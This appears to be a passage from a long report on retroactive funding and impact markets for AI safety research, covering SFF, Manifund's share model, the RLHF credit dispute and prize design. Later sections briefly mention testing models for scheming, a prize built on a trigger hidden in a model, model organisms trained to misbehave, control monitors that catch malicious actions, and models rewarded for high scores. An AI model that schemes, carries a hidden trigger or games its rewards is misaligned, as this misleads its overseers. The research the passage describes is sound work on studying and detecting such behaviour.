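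The panel is also short of time. Mowshowitz, who has served on it four times, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and that recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on it, or about nine minutes per application. He spent considerably longer, and in some past rounds several times as long, but still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". A speculator's grant may therefore settle badly because nobody on the panel had time to understand the project.

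The settlement also doesn't reveal good projects that speculators missed. SFF says that over 95% of the applications its panels evaluated had received a speculation grant, although a recommender can add others. If every speculator passes over a project, the panel will probably never assess it, and no speculator loses budget for missing it. Lightcone Commons doesn't require an early grant, so its evaluators can also find projects that every direct grantor overlooked. They are also under less time pressure, because they can ignore applications outside their field.

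However, Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators before anyone knows how the work turned out. They receive 2% of the money that funders allocate on their advice, so an evaluator who directs $3 million earns $60,000 whether the projects succeed or fail. The fee pays for many hours of work, but it rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust rather than for judging projects correctly.

A funder would want to know whether well-repaid grantors choose better projects before treating a large budget as a sign of good judgment. SFF's description of its programme gives no figures on this, and its lists of grants don't show which speculator made each one. SFF could check using records it must already have. It could ask researchers to rate what the organisations it funded in 2023 have since produced, without telling them who chose each grant or how it settled, and compare the ratings with the settlements.

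Lightcone Commons may make such checks easier, because evaluators in later rounds will be able to read comments that others shared about an applicant in earlier ones. When an organisation applies again after two or three years, evaluators could compare what it has done with what each earlier evaluator expected.

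## Manifund's 2026 model of shares in AI safety charities

SFF and Lightcone Commons settle the reward for an early grant once, usually within months. In 2026 Manifund proposed a model based on startup investing, in which the reward could keep changing for years. A donation to a charity would buy a share of the charity's past and future impact. The donor could hold the share while its value rose or fell, or sell it to a later funder and give away the proceeds.

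Nobody had traded such shares, so Manifund built a demonstration called Impact Exchange, which treats past donations as purchases. It covers five organisations:

- Timaeus, a research group that studied how neural networks develop during training
- MATS, which trains AI safety researchers
- Lightcone Infrastructure
- Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI
- the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

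The exchange's valuations follow from an assumed schedule of share sales and from how much money each organisation later raised. Some grants show large gains by this method, although nobody has offered to buy the stakes at these values. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $343,000 in 2022, and the exchange now values that stake at more than $4 million. A grants programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism gave $86,000 in 2017 to what became Lightcone, and the value of that stake peaked at $6.5 million.

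### The share schedule

Every organisation starts with 1 million shares. The model combines all the donations in a year into one round, and everyone who gives that year pays the same price per share. In the first year, the organisation issues enough new shares to make up 1/5 of its equity after the round. This fraction falls to 1/6 in the second year and 1/7 in the third, following the formula 1/(*t* + 5), where *t* is the number of years since the first round.

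Manifund's example is an imaginary charity, the Widget Research Institute, which raises $1 million in its first year. Aria gives $200,000 and Ben gives $800,000. Together they receive a fifth of the equity, which values the institute at $5 million. The next year, Charlie gives $1.5 million for a sixth of the equity, which values the institute at $9 million. Aria's share falls from 4% to about 3.3%, but its value rises from $200,000 to $300,000. The third row below adds a leaner year to Manifund's example.

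| Year | Money raised | New shares | Price per share | Valuation | Aria's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 250,000 | $4.00 | $5 million | $200,000 |
| 2 | $1,500,000 | 250,000 | $6.00 | $9 million | $300,000 |
| 3 | $900,000 | 250,000 | $3.60 | $6.3 million | $180,000 |

The number of new shares is the same every year. Before the round in year *t*, the institute has 250,000 × (*t* + 4) shares. Another 250,000 brings the total to 250,000 × (*t* + 5), so the new shares are exactly 1/(*t* + 5) of it. The price of a share is therefore the money raised that year divided by 250,000, and

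donor's return = money raised this year / money raised in the year of purchase.

The calculation uses nothing else about the charity. Valuations on the exchange are easy to misread because the formula lets them rise even when donors don't profit. In the example, the valuation is higher in the third year than in the first, yet Aria has lost a tenth of her money. If a charity raises exactly $1 million every year, its valuation goes from $5 million to $6 million to $7 million without any donor gaining anything. Manifund points out that most of the five valuations have risen over time, but steady funding alone would produce that increase.

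The timing of grants also affects donors' stakes. If a charity receives $3 million at once to cover three years, its earlier donors' stakes rise to three times what they would have been with $1 million a year. The stakes then fall sharply the next time the charity raises a small sum, even if its work and budget haven't changed.

Manifund took the opening 20% from startup practice and defended it with another example. A donor gives $1 million in a charity's first year, and the charity does $1 million of good a year for five years and then closes. The donor's fifth of that $5 million is worth $1 million, so the donor breaks even if the charity raises nothing more. If the charity holds a round in each of the other four years, the first donor ends up with a ninth, worth about $556,000. All the donors together then own five-ninths of the charity's impact, and the rest is held in the original million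 shares, which no donor bought. Manifund describes the schedule as a default and would let charities negotiate their own terms.

### The $143,000 given to Timaeus

Manifund's favourite example is a grant that four of its own regrantors made in August 2023. They gave Timaeus $143,000, its first research funding, for what was then a six-month project. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, also judged the forecasting projects that year. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new AI alignment research nonprofit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

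Manifund (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, a return of about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth a notional $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had cost in total.

Manifund's 20% figure for Timaeus's share of the credit for Resolution is a guess. Resolution lists seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Manifund thought Timaeus might deserve about half the credit, but chose a lower figure because much of it might belong to Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving might have given Irving almost as much without Timaeus, or it might have backed him only because the two teams were joining.

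The $160 million is also a maximum. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The table shows what the regrantors' stake would be worth under different assumptions.

| Credit given to Timaeus | Return on the full $160 million | Stake | Return on the $108 million base | Stake |
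|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 times | $1.91 million | 9 times | $1.29 million |
| 10% | 27 times | $3.82 million | 18 times | $2.58 million |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.63 million | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| 50% | 133 times | $19.08 million | 90 times | $12.88 million |

For this one grant to repay the whole regranting programme, Timaeus needs about 14% of the credit if Resolution receives everything, and just over 20% if Resolution receives only the base.

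The rule that combines a year's donations into one round matters even more. Manifund's regrantors gave in August 2023 and SFF gave in November, but under the model both pay the same price per share. If the August donations had been a separate round, they would have bought 250,000 shares, as many as the $32 million bought in 2026, and the regrantors' stake would be worth $32 million instead of $7.6 million. An impact market is supposed to reward early donors, but this model doesn't reward giving earlier within the same year.

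Almost all of the gain came from one grant by a single funder. Based on the two 2025 grants, the stake would have been worth about $830,000 at the end of that year. It then rose about ninefold because of the later grant. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) presents that grant as a bet on the future, an example of betting big "from the start" on a new organisation led by Irving. This is consistent with shares that cover future impact, but it is little evidence of what Timaeus discovered with the money it received in 2023.

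The return also doesn't measure counterfactual impact. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the early money let the group start months sooner. SFF's larger grant arrived that autumn, so Timaeus would probably have existed anyway. If so, the regrantors gave it a head start of a few months, but in the model they get almost a quarter of everything the 2023 donors own. Manifund argues that a few months can be very valuable, because in one forecast the leading AI company has only a three-month lead when it fully automates its research. This is a reasonable argument for giving quickly, but it plays no part in calculating the figure of 53 times.

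A return also needs to be compared with growth in the field's funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A charity whose income grew at the same rate would show a sixfold return for its 2024 donors. Timaeus did far better than that on Manifund's assumptions. But the $7.6 million is only about one and a half times the cost of the whole programme, so Manifund would have to value its other regrants before claiming that its regrantors had outperformed the field.

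### Scoring donors by what other donors do

Commenters on the demonstration objected that the model tracks how much money charities raise rather than how much good they do. One of them said it measures how well a donor anticipated other donors' giving.

Investors in companies also try to anticipate each other, but the commenter argued that a company's profits eventually show whose guess was right. A dollar of profit is also worth the same whether a grocery chain or an AI company earns it, while charities have no such common unit. If a donor gives $1 million to a malaria charity instead of an animal charity, an outsider can't tell whether she thinks the malaria charity is better run, cares more about people than animals, or is spending money that she can use only for global health.

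Donors to AI safety charities at least share a rough goal, but one funder is much larger than the others. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as all the other listed funders combined. A donor who wanted a high score on the exchange would do best to study Coefficient Giving's tastes, much as investors in 2023 studied Alexander's.

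Lightcone's valuation, for example, has fallen over the past few years because Coefficient Giving reduced its support. Manifund remarks that someone watching the market might see a good buying opportunity, which implies that the price could be too low. Under the schedule, though, anyone who backed Lightcone before the cut would look like a worse judge of charities, regardless of what Lightcone has achieved since.

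A large funder can also raise its own score. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder, so its 2026 grant increased the value of the shares it had "bought" from Timaeus in 2025. If its two 2025 grants were all that Timaeus raised that year, their value grew ninefold because of its own later grant. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn top the exchange's list of donors. Their rank surely reflects good choices in part, but the list would be more informative if it excluded the effect of a donor's own later gifts, as SFF ignores speculators' own ratings.

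Manifund replied that the signal isn't useless, because large funders evaluate a charity's impact when they decide how much to give. It also argued that estimates of past work improve as people see more of the consequences. Both points have some merit. Coefficient Giving employs full-time specialists who can ask questions that the public can't, so its willingness to pay is better evidence than a stranger's.

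But these evaluations are mostly about what a charity will do next, and they are getting faster. Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. So two people who are mainly judging a charity's plans may set the price of all its past work.

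Manifund hopes that if a charity's research unexpectedly pays off after ten years, its valuation will rise sharply. That could happen if people were trading the shares. In the demonstration, however, a price changes only when a charity raises money, so a charity that had closed before its research paid off would keep its last valuation.

Some of Manifund's own successes would be invisible for the same reason. In an appeal for new donations, Manifund (2026) lists a $190,000 regrant to a PhD student and an undergraduate, who paid consultants to help write roughly 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge. The questions became the standard test for methods that make a language model forget such knowledge. Once the project was finished, it didn't need another funding round. Another regrantee, Joseph Bloom, used $25,000 partly to release software that many interpretability researchers now use. He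 then stopped raising money because he had done well enough to get a job at the UK AI Security Institute.

Manifund found these cases more simply, by asking Anthropic's Claude to rank all its past regrants in hindsight. Manifund drew its published list from Claude's top five choices and its eighth. Claude's judgment is open to dispute, but it was asked to assess the work itself.

Manifund agrees that it needs more than fundraising data, and suggests making rough cost-effectiveness estimates for each charity and building markets around them. An earlier attempt at such estimates, *GiveWell for AI safety*, lasted a week. Its author couldn't cover all 50-plus organisations in the field and first had to work out how to sort them. Someone would still have to settle the bets in a market based on such estimates, but traders would at least be predicting a judgment of the work instead of the next donation.

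### Why buy an early donor's shares?

Another commenter asked why a later donor who cares about impact would pay an earlier donor instead of giving the money to the charity. Manifund's model has only donors, whereas Alexander's investors wanted a profit. All the money stays in charity, as it did in Manifund's 2024 round, so Manifund is less worried about investors backing harmful projects.

The best answer is that the purchase gives more money to someone who has chosen well. A foundation with $7.6 million could give it to Resolution, or buy the Timaeus stake and let the four regrantors find the next Timaeus. Buying the stake makes sense if the foundation trusts the regrantors to find better opportunities than it can. SFF does the same without shares when it enlarges a speculator's budget.

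However, one success out of many grants is weak evidence for such trust, and a foundation that wanted to back the regrantors could give them a budget. Shares would help only if the foundation could learn from them whom to trust. Manifund thinks its donors would also be happy to keep valuable shares for the prestige, so it doesn't consider a committed retro funder essential at the start. It half-seriously names a future aligned AI as a possible final buyer. Prestige may be enough to keep people taking part, but it wouldn't give a good small donor more money to donate.

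### Chen's case for ordinary companies

In September 2026 Austin Chen said that Manifund's small trials hadn't been worth the complication, because few people have the judgment of a good early investor and organising a round is expensive.

He also described offering a session on the future of impact markets at a conference earlier that year, where the speakers included Christiano, Alexander and Habryka. Nobody signed up. One session is weak evidence, but these were the people most likely to be interested.

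Chen still calls impact markets the best system he knows for coordinating charity on a large scale, and he thinks language models might now reduce the cost of pricing unusual assets. But he no longer thinks impact markets need a new kind of certificate. He suggests founders start ordinary companies or public benefit corporations (companies with a stated social purpose), and safety funders could buy real shares in them.

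Suppose a small fund pays $500,000 for a tenth of a new research company. Some years later, a large foundation decides the company's work was excellent. It could pay the company a $20 million prize. If the company distributed all of it, the fund would receive $2 million before tax. Or the foundation could invest at a higher valuation and offer to buy the fund's shares. Courts and lawyers already know how to handle shares, salaries and disputes between owners, so nobody would have to invent rules like those for hypercerts.

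This plan makes sense for safety work that somebody will pay for. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before they released new models. Manifund estimates that Apollo's public benefit corporation raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Manifund's regrantors had given Apollo $335,000 in 2023, and Manifund counts that funding as having earned a tenfold return in impact. If Apollo sells enough tests, its owners will eventually learn whether investors valued it too highly.

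However, they will learn what the tests are worth to customers, and some of those customers may be the companies whose models Apollo examines. An AI company might gladly pay for a test that helps it release a product but have no use for one that shows it should wait. Profits would then tie the share price to the tests' commercial value rather than to how much they improve safety.

The plan does much less for work without customers. Resolution is pursuing theories and experiments that might give people justified confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it. It intends to publish openly by default, and it wants to stay independent of the AI companies, partly so that it can raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles. It is hard to see who would buy this research apart from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that already pays for all of it. It is also hard to see who would buy the work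 of a lobbying group, or a paper that persuades a company to abandon a dangerous method. If Resolution were a company, its early backers would know what fraction they owned, but they would still be waiting for Coefficient Giving to decide what the research was worth and pay for it.

Coefficient Giving invests in companies but has chosen not to keep the gains. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, would by default donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). According to Manifund's bulletin, the donations are meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work free of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect, and the investments may total hundreds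 of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

That is a good reason, and the malaria charity will use the money well. But in startup investing, people who choose well get more to invest, which is the feature Manifund most wanted to copy, and giving the profit away removes it. If one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers finds a great safety company, the profit will go to bednets instead of the grantmaker's next investments. Smaller funds could still keep their gains and reinvest them.

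### Since the demonstration

Manifund hoped to add paper trading soon, so that people could bid for shares with charitable dollars or play money. After that, it wanted charities to raise real money on the exchange, which would show whether anyone wanted to trade the shares afterwards. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026. Manifund's bulletin, updated on 1 November, describes its public funding platform, its regrantors and a $500,000 fund led by Abramovitch, but no trading in shares. Chen said impact markets were not Manifund's main focus for the coming month.

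The exchange also lacks complete records. Manifund found it surprisingly hard to collect data on even five organisations, and two large funders, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic, generally don't publish their grants. A return looks too high if a donation is missing from the year of purchase, and too low if one is missing from the latest year. Coefficient Giving's public database doesn't include the $160 million grant to Resolution that made the Timaeus donation famous, so anyone who relied on the database would have missed it.

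A fall in the price of AI companies would also test the model. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose most of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both depend heavily on AI investments. If they had to cut their giving by 80%, and the charities on the exchange lost income in proportion, every earlier donor's stake would lose 80% of its value, even though the research those donors had paid for would be just as good.

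The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small programme that Max Harms manages at Lightcone Infrastructure, has paid for finished AI safety research without shares or investors. It supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people. By the end of September 2026 it had awarded $75,000 in retroactive prizes, and it hoped to add more than $60,000 in December.

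## Whether AI safety research can be judged in time

A prize committee can decide within months whether a new paper is good, but finding out whether the paper made AI safer may take decades. Investors who paid for the work at the start will want a bigger reward the longer they wait.

### The cost of waiting

The earlier rule for investors left out the wait. If investors want a yearly return *r*, the payment for a success has to be at least

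*V* = *C* × (1 + *r*)^*t* / (*p* × *j*),

where *C* is the project's cost, *t* is the number of years until the verdict, *p* is the chance of success and *j* is the chance that a willing and competent judge will exist by then. The table applies this to the project that costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of success, with investors who want 10% a year.

| Wait | Judge certain to exist | 50% chance of a judge | 10% risk each year of losing the judge |
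|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $55,000 | $110,000 | $61,000 |
| 5 years | $80,500 | $161,000 | $136,000 |
| 20 years | $336,000 | $673,000 | $2.8 million |

The $60,000 payment in the earlier example would satisfy these investors only if it came within about 23 months, even if a judge were certain to appear. The risk in the last column isn't especially pessimistic. The Future Fund collapsed within a year of opening, and Optimism paused its programme a little over four years after the first round. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that once a project has done good, the funder can save money by finding an excuse not to pay.

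Interest alone doesn't make late payment expensive, because the funder's money can grow too. If a funder sets aside $50,000 today and earns 10% a year, it will have the $336,000 after twenty years. Oscar Delaney, who argued for AI safety prizes in 2026, thinks donors with fast-growing investments have reason to pay later, since waiting could easily more than double what they have to give. But investors who can buy the same shares will want the same return. The drawbacks of a long wait are the risk that nobody pays and the loss of the good the money could have done in the meantime.

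In the discussion *Retroactive funding for alignment*, a member of the team behind AI Safety Impact Markets suggests a chain of retro funders with different time horizons. One might buy the certificate after a year for $55,000 and sell it to another after five years for $80,500. The original investors would wait only a year, and the researchers would have their work judged early. But the price would rise just as fast, and the first funder would have to trust that the second will buy the certificate. The team never managed to start such a chain because it lacked retro funders.

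### Why more time may not help

Suppose a judge is willing to wait, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. That is very weak evidence about any one project. Imagine a project that, if it works, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. A judge who gave it a 50% chance of working, and then sees that humanity has survived, should raise that figure to

0.91 / (0.91 + 0.90) ≈ 50.3%.

The same member of the Impact Markets team suggested paying out if humanity survives another year, survives the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or survives a year alongside it. Anyone could check whether these conditions held. But survival would hardly help the funder decide which of a hundred projects to pay.

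If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to pay the reward. A promised reward is therefore worth least to the people most worried about catastrophe. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction before the payment date needs twice the sum to make the same bet. An investor whose project helped cause the disaster would also owe nothing beyond the original investment.

Researchers also share credit with the people whose ideas they built on and those who later applied their work. Experts can still disagree about whether a piece of work helped or harmed long after its influence is clear. One of the best-known methods to come out of AI safety has had both problems.

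### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a program to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the AI to produce outputs that the program scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to choose between short video clips, because a good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Developers later used the method to turn language models into helpful assistants.

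Dividing the credit for RLHF would be difficult. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* traces the method to a 2008 system called TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions, and dates its first use on language models to 2019. In his own history of the work, Christiano says that Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real instead of simulated human feedback in the first project. He adds that Alec Radford helped him build an early prototype with language models, and that Geoffrey Irving started the larger team that finished the first language-model project.

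Judging whether the work did good is harder still. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solutions, and that building them lets people study how they fail instead of guessing. He acknowledged the downside that more useful AI attracts more investment. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

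Oliver Habryka of Lightcone thought the harm was much greater. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He expected training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well.

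Habryka and Christiano's disagreement narrowed as they talked. Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept a 2% to 5% increase in investment. Christiano guessed that this might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought the extra money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. They roughly agreed on the size of the effect but still disagreed about how much it mattered.

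New evidence arrived within weeks but didn't settle the matter. Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved erratically. Habryka, guessing from outside the company, believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its failure as a sign of how much the method mattered commercially. Other commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, but the two may also have learned from different data, and only the companies could have run a comparison that ruled out such differences.

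The physicist Michael Nielsen sided with the critics. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), he thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into posting offensive messages, AI would still be getting minor mentions deep inside the newspaper. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argued that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers have good intentions.

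One commenter on Christiano's essay thought it undermined itself. If other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. He is right, but it means that a retro funder has to judge what an earlier start was worth, and nobody can observe what would have happened if RLHF had come two years later.

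By 2026 people knew much more about RLHF's strengths and limits. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) counts it as good news that alignment kept improving after AI became too capable for people to supervise reliably, since progress might have stalled as RLHF reached its limits. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The 2017 paper will look like a necessary first step if later methods that build on RLHF succeed, but it may look like something that made dangerous systems easier to sell if they fail. A retro funder could have known by 2023 that RLHF worked, but nine years after the paper was published, the funder still couldn't know whether to pay for the work.

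*What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, argues that the alignment community set out to advance safety faster than capabilities and mostly did the reverse. One commenter asked how the author was judging what would have happened if nobody had worked publicly on alignment. Another suspected that no available strategy would have done much better, because capabilities were easier to advance.

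### A tool that rose and fell

Opinions of sparse autoencoders changed much faster. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits the activity inside a language model into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognisable concept, so that they could see which concepts a model was using. In 2023 several teams, including one at Anthropic, reported that many features matched such concepts. The next year Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. When its researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

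In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler method was better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and the team moved much of its effort elsewhere. Other researchers thought the autoencoders could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody had known to look for. In 2026 Delaney cited the decline of sparse autoencoders as a reason not to tie prizes to particular approaches, because an approach may seem much less relevant a year later.

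A retroactive funder would probably have paid far more for the research in mid-2024 than in mid-2025. By mid-2025 the funder would have had better evidence, because researchers had compared the tool with an alternative on the same task. No one has run such a test of whether RLHF reduced the risk from AI. But the comparison measured how well the tool worked, which is only part of the research's value. Learning that a popular method disappoints can save other people years of work, and a funder that pays only for successes, as Christiano and Grace did in 2015, would pay nothing for it.

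### How well people judge the long run

A judge who doesn't want to wait has to predict later effects from early results, as the judges of Mehta's unfinished marketplace did in 2023. David Rhys-Bernard tested how well people make such predictions, in a study that investors in the same round supported with $3,000. He chose seven randomised experiments that had measured their effects for at least five years, and collected almost 26,000 forecasts of their short-run and long-run results from 511 people.

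Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. Rhys-Bernard reported on Manifund that the forecasters also beat the academics when he scored the whole range of results they thought likely, but not when he scored only their central guess. Every group was overconfident, but the forecasters were less so, which gave them their advantage. According to Alexander's account of the study, the forecasters also strongly overestimated how closely long-run outcomes follow short-run ones. A retroactive funder who sees good results after one year is therefore likely to be too confident about the results after ten years.

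These experiments were also easier to judge than most safety research, because each had a control group and eventually a measured outcome. Rhys-Bernard could measure how wrong the forecasts were, which nobody can yet do for predictions about RLHF.

Even technology companies, which run large numbers of experiments on their users, know little about how effects change over time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) attributes this partly to the cost of running long experiments. Researchers often try to avoid long experiments by using surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. Many of these methods assume that the early measurements capture every way the treatment affects the outcome. They also tend to assume a single, fixed treatment, whereas companies keep changing their products during the test. Safety methods also change as other people adapt them, so the version a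 judge sees after ten years may have little in common with the original.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found that most arguments about whether they were possible relied on anecdotes about a few that had come true or failed. It decided to keep recording numerical forecasts about its own work so that it might eventually learn how good they were.

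Some communities already review old work on a schedule. Each December, LessWrong users review posts from the previous calendar year, and the site features about fifty that they think have lasted best. The review therefore comes between one and two years after a post is published. The site also displays a forecast of the result. In early December 2026, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the danger of human extinction from AI, had a 29% forecast chance of reaching the top fifty.

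Authors therefore get a forecast and later a verdict, and nobody needs to own anything. But the review only shows which posts the site's readers still value, and those readers may all be wrong about AI in the same way. It works best as a check on short-lived enthusiasm, since a post that excited people for a week has to compete a year later with posts they used.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gives a test-of-time award to papers it published about ten years earlier. The 2017 RLHF paper appeared there and would be due for consideration in 2027, along with the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The award recognises influence, which is much easier to establish than benefit. One of the 2024 winners was the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a technique that later made convincing fake photographs easy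 to produce.

Early influence can also be misleading. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in 2017 that highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but that this advantage took many years to appear and was absent in the first three. A funder that judged papers by early citations would therefore tend to underpay for the most original ones. Waiting fifteen years would correct the mistake, but by then the researchers might have quit for lack of money.

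### Work that someone can check soon

Much safety work can be judged sooner. In arguing for prizes, Delaney sorts this work by how clearly a funder can specify a result in advance and how easily someone can verify it.

| Kind of work | What a judge could check | Suited to a prize? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute verification | whether a device meets a technical specification | yes, the most promising |
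| Interpretability | whether someone has found a behaviour hidden in a model | for some problems |
| AI control | how often a weaker model catches a stronger one misbehaving | partly |
| Alignment science | experts' opinions of papers and results | only with subjective judging |
| Policy | whether a policy was a good idea and who brought it about | probably not |

Compute verification means checking what people are using AI chips for. Governments would need to do this if they agreed to limit the training of new models. One proposal is to refit data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a set number of the necessary devices, or reward the first working prototype that met its cost and quality targets. Engineers could test the prototype immediately, but they couldn't tell whether governments would ever use it.

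The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a prize for interpretability. They hid a trigger in a publicly available language model and offered $50,000 to people who could work out what it was. Because the judges had planted the trigger, they could check answers without waiting or having to agree on what counted as useful. However, a planted trigger may be easier to find than a dangerous tendency that arose by accident in training.

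Researchers use the same approach outside competitions. They train AI models, called "model organisms", to misbehave in known ways. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, this lets them test alignment methods in settings where they can measure success and failure. Delaney suggests a similar prize for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that reliably flags malicious actions by a stronger model, within a fixed computing budget.

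For alignment research in general, Delaney doubts that anyone could write down a solution in enough detail. A donor could offer billions of dollars for "solving" alignment and pay once a varied panel of experts agreed that someone had, but that verdict would come only at the end. Delaney expects many smaller advances along the way and prefers to reward those, perhaps through yearly prizes for the best papers, though reading the entries would take a lot of experts' time.

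The size of the prize may matter less than donors expect. One commenter thought that cheap book-review contests were very good at finding talented writers, while some essay contests with large prizes disappointed. Organisers also have to seek out entrants and give them quick feedback. Even a clear target doesn't guarantee that entrants or their backers will profit. In the Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize. They could also hope for fame or a future business, which few safety researchers can.

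In policy work, a checkable target can miss what matters. In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated what further donations to many AI safety projects would achieve by the end of 2028, and defined success in terms that outsiders could verify. For the research group Forethought, success required two official documents from governments or leading AI companies that cited its new work as a basis for action. FutureSearch kept its estimates low, largely because such bodies rarely give public credit to outsiders. It noted that many labs and government institutes already privately use tools from another group, Transluce. Some of the dependencies in software networks can at least be counted, but a policy researcher could change a minister's mind and still fail a test like this.

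Opinions of a policy can also reverse once people see what companies do with it. Under responsible scaling policies, AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic pioneered these policies with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and an early retroactive funder might have paid well for the idea. *Have we already lost?*, published in April 2026, concludes that the original vision now seems unlikely to work, because other companies adopted weaker policies and Anthropic loosened its own. A few years were enough to show this, but not whether the companies would have behaved even worse without the policies.

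### If AI progress is fast

Rapid progress could shorten the wait. If it takes three years instead of twenty to settle the dispute over RLHF, the payment in the first example falls from $336,000 to about $67,000. AI could also do much of the judging. Delaney argues that a funder who pays later can use advanced AI to evaluate the results, which would save time for the few people who understand the field.

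An AI judge could read every paper, rerun the code and trace who borrowed which idea, but it would still lack a record of what would have happened without the research. It might also share a flaw with the systems alignment researchers are trying to fix. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and an AI trained to match experts' verdicts could learn their tastes along with their knowledge.

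Funders could test now whether AI models judge safety research better than human grantmakers do. They could ask a model whose training data ends in 2023 to price research from the two years before, then compare its prices, and those grantmakers set at the time, with what a new panel thinks of the work today. The panel could also be wrong, but if the model predicted the panel's verdicts no better than the grantmakers did, using AI judges would save labour without improving the decisions.

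The opposing argument is that the verdict will come too late to be useful. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano warned a Toronto audience that the danger could come within three years. In the interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. He also thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

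A delayed payment can still motivate researchers, because they act on the promise of it. But a funder's judgment can teach them what works only if they have time to use it. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 and a funder judges today's papers in 2030, the promise of payment may have led to better papers, but the judgment will come too late to improve any research done before superintelligence.

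Short timelines also make investors less patient. Many investors are donors who want to spend any repayment on more safety work. Suppose such a donor thinks a dollar does twice as much good this year as it will next year. She would need a return of 100% a year, so after three years the successful $10,000 project would have to pay $400,000. That is more than an investor who wants 10% a year would need after twenty years.

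On balance, fast progress makes quick judgments more valuable and slow ones less valuable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that alignment will take many rounds of experiments, and that people can't wait for AI to solve it because companies keep deploying AI in higher-stakes settings. Researchers doing such experiments need to hear within weeks which results other people could reproduce or use. A funder can provide that feedback with small prizes or, as a commenter on *What happened to impact markets* suggested, give its best grantees extra money to use as they wish. Chen thought Coefficient Giving was already doing more of this, though he would also like the early funders to be repaid.

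### Payment from a future AI

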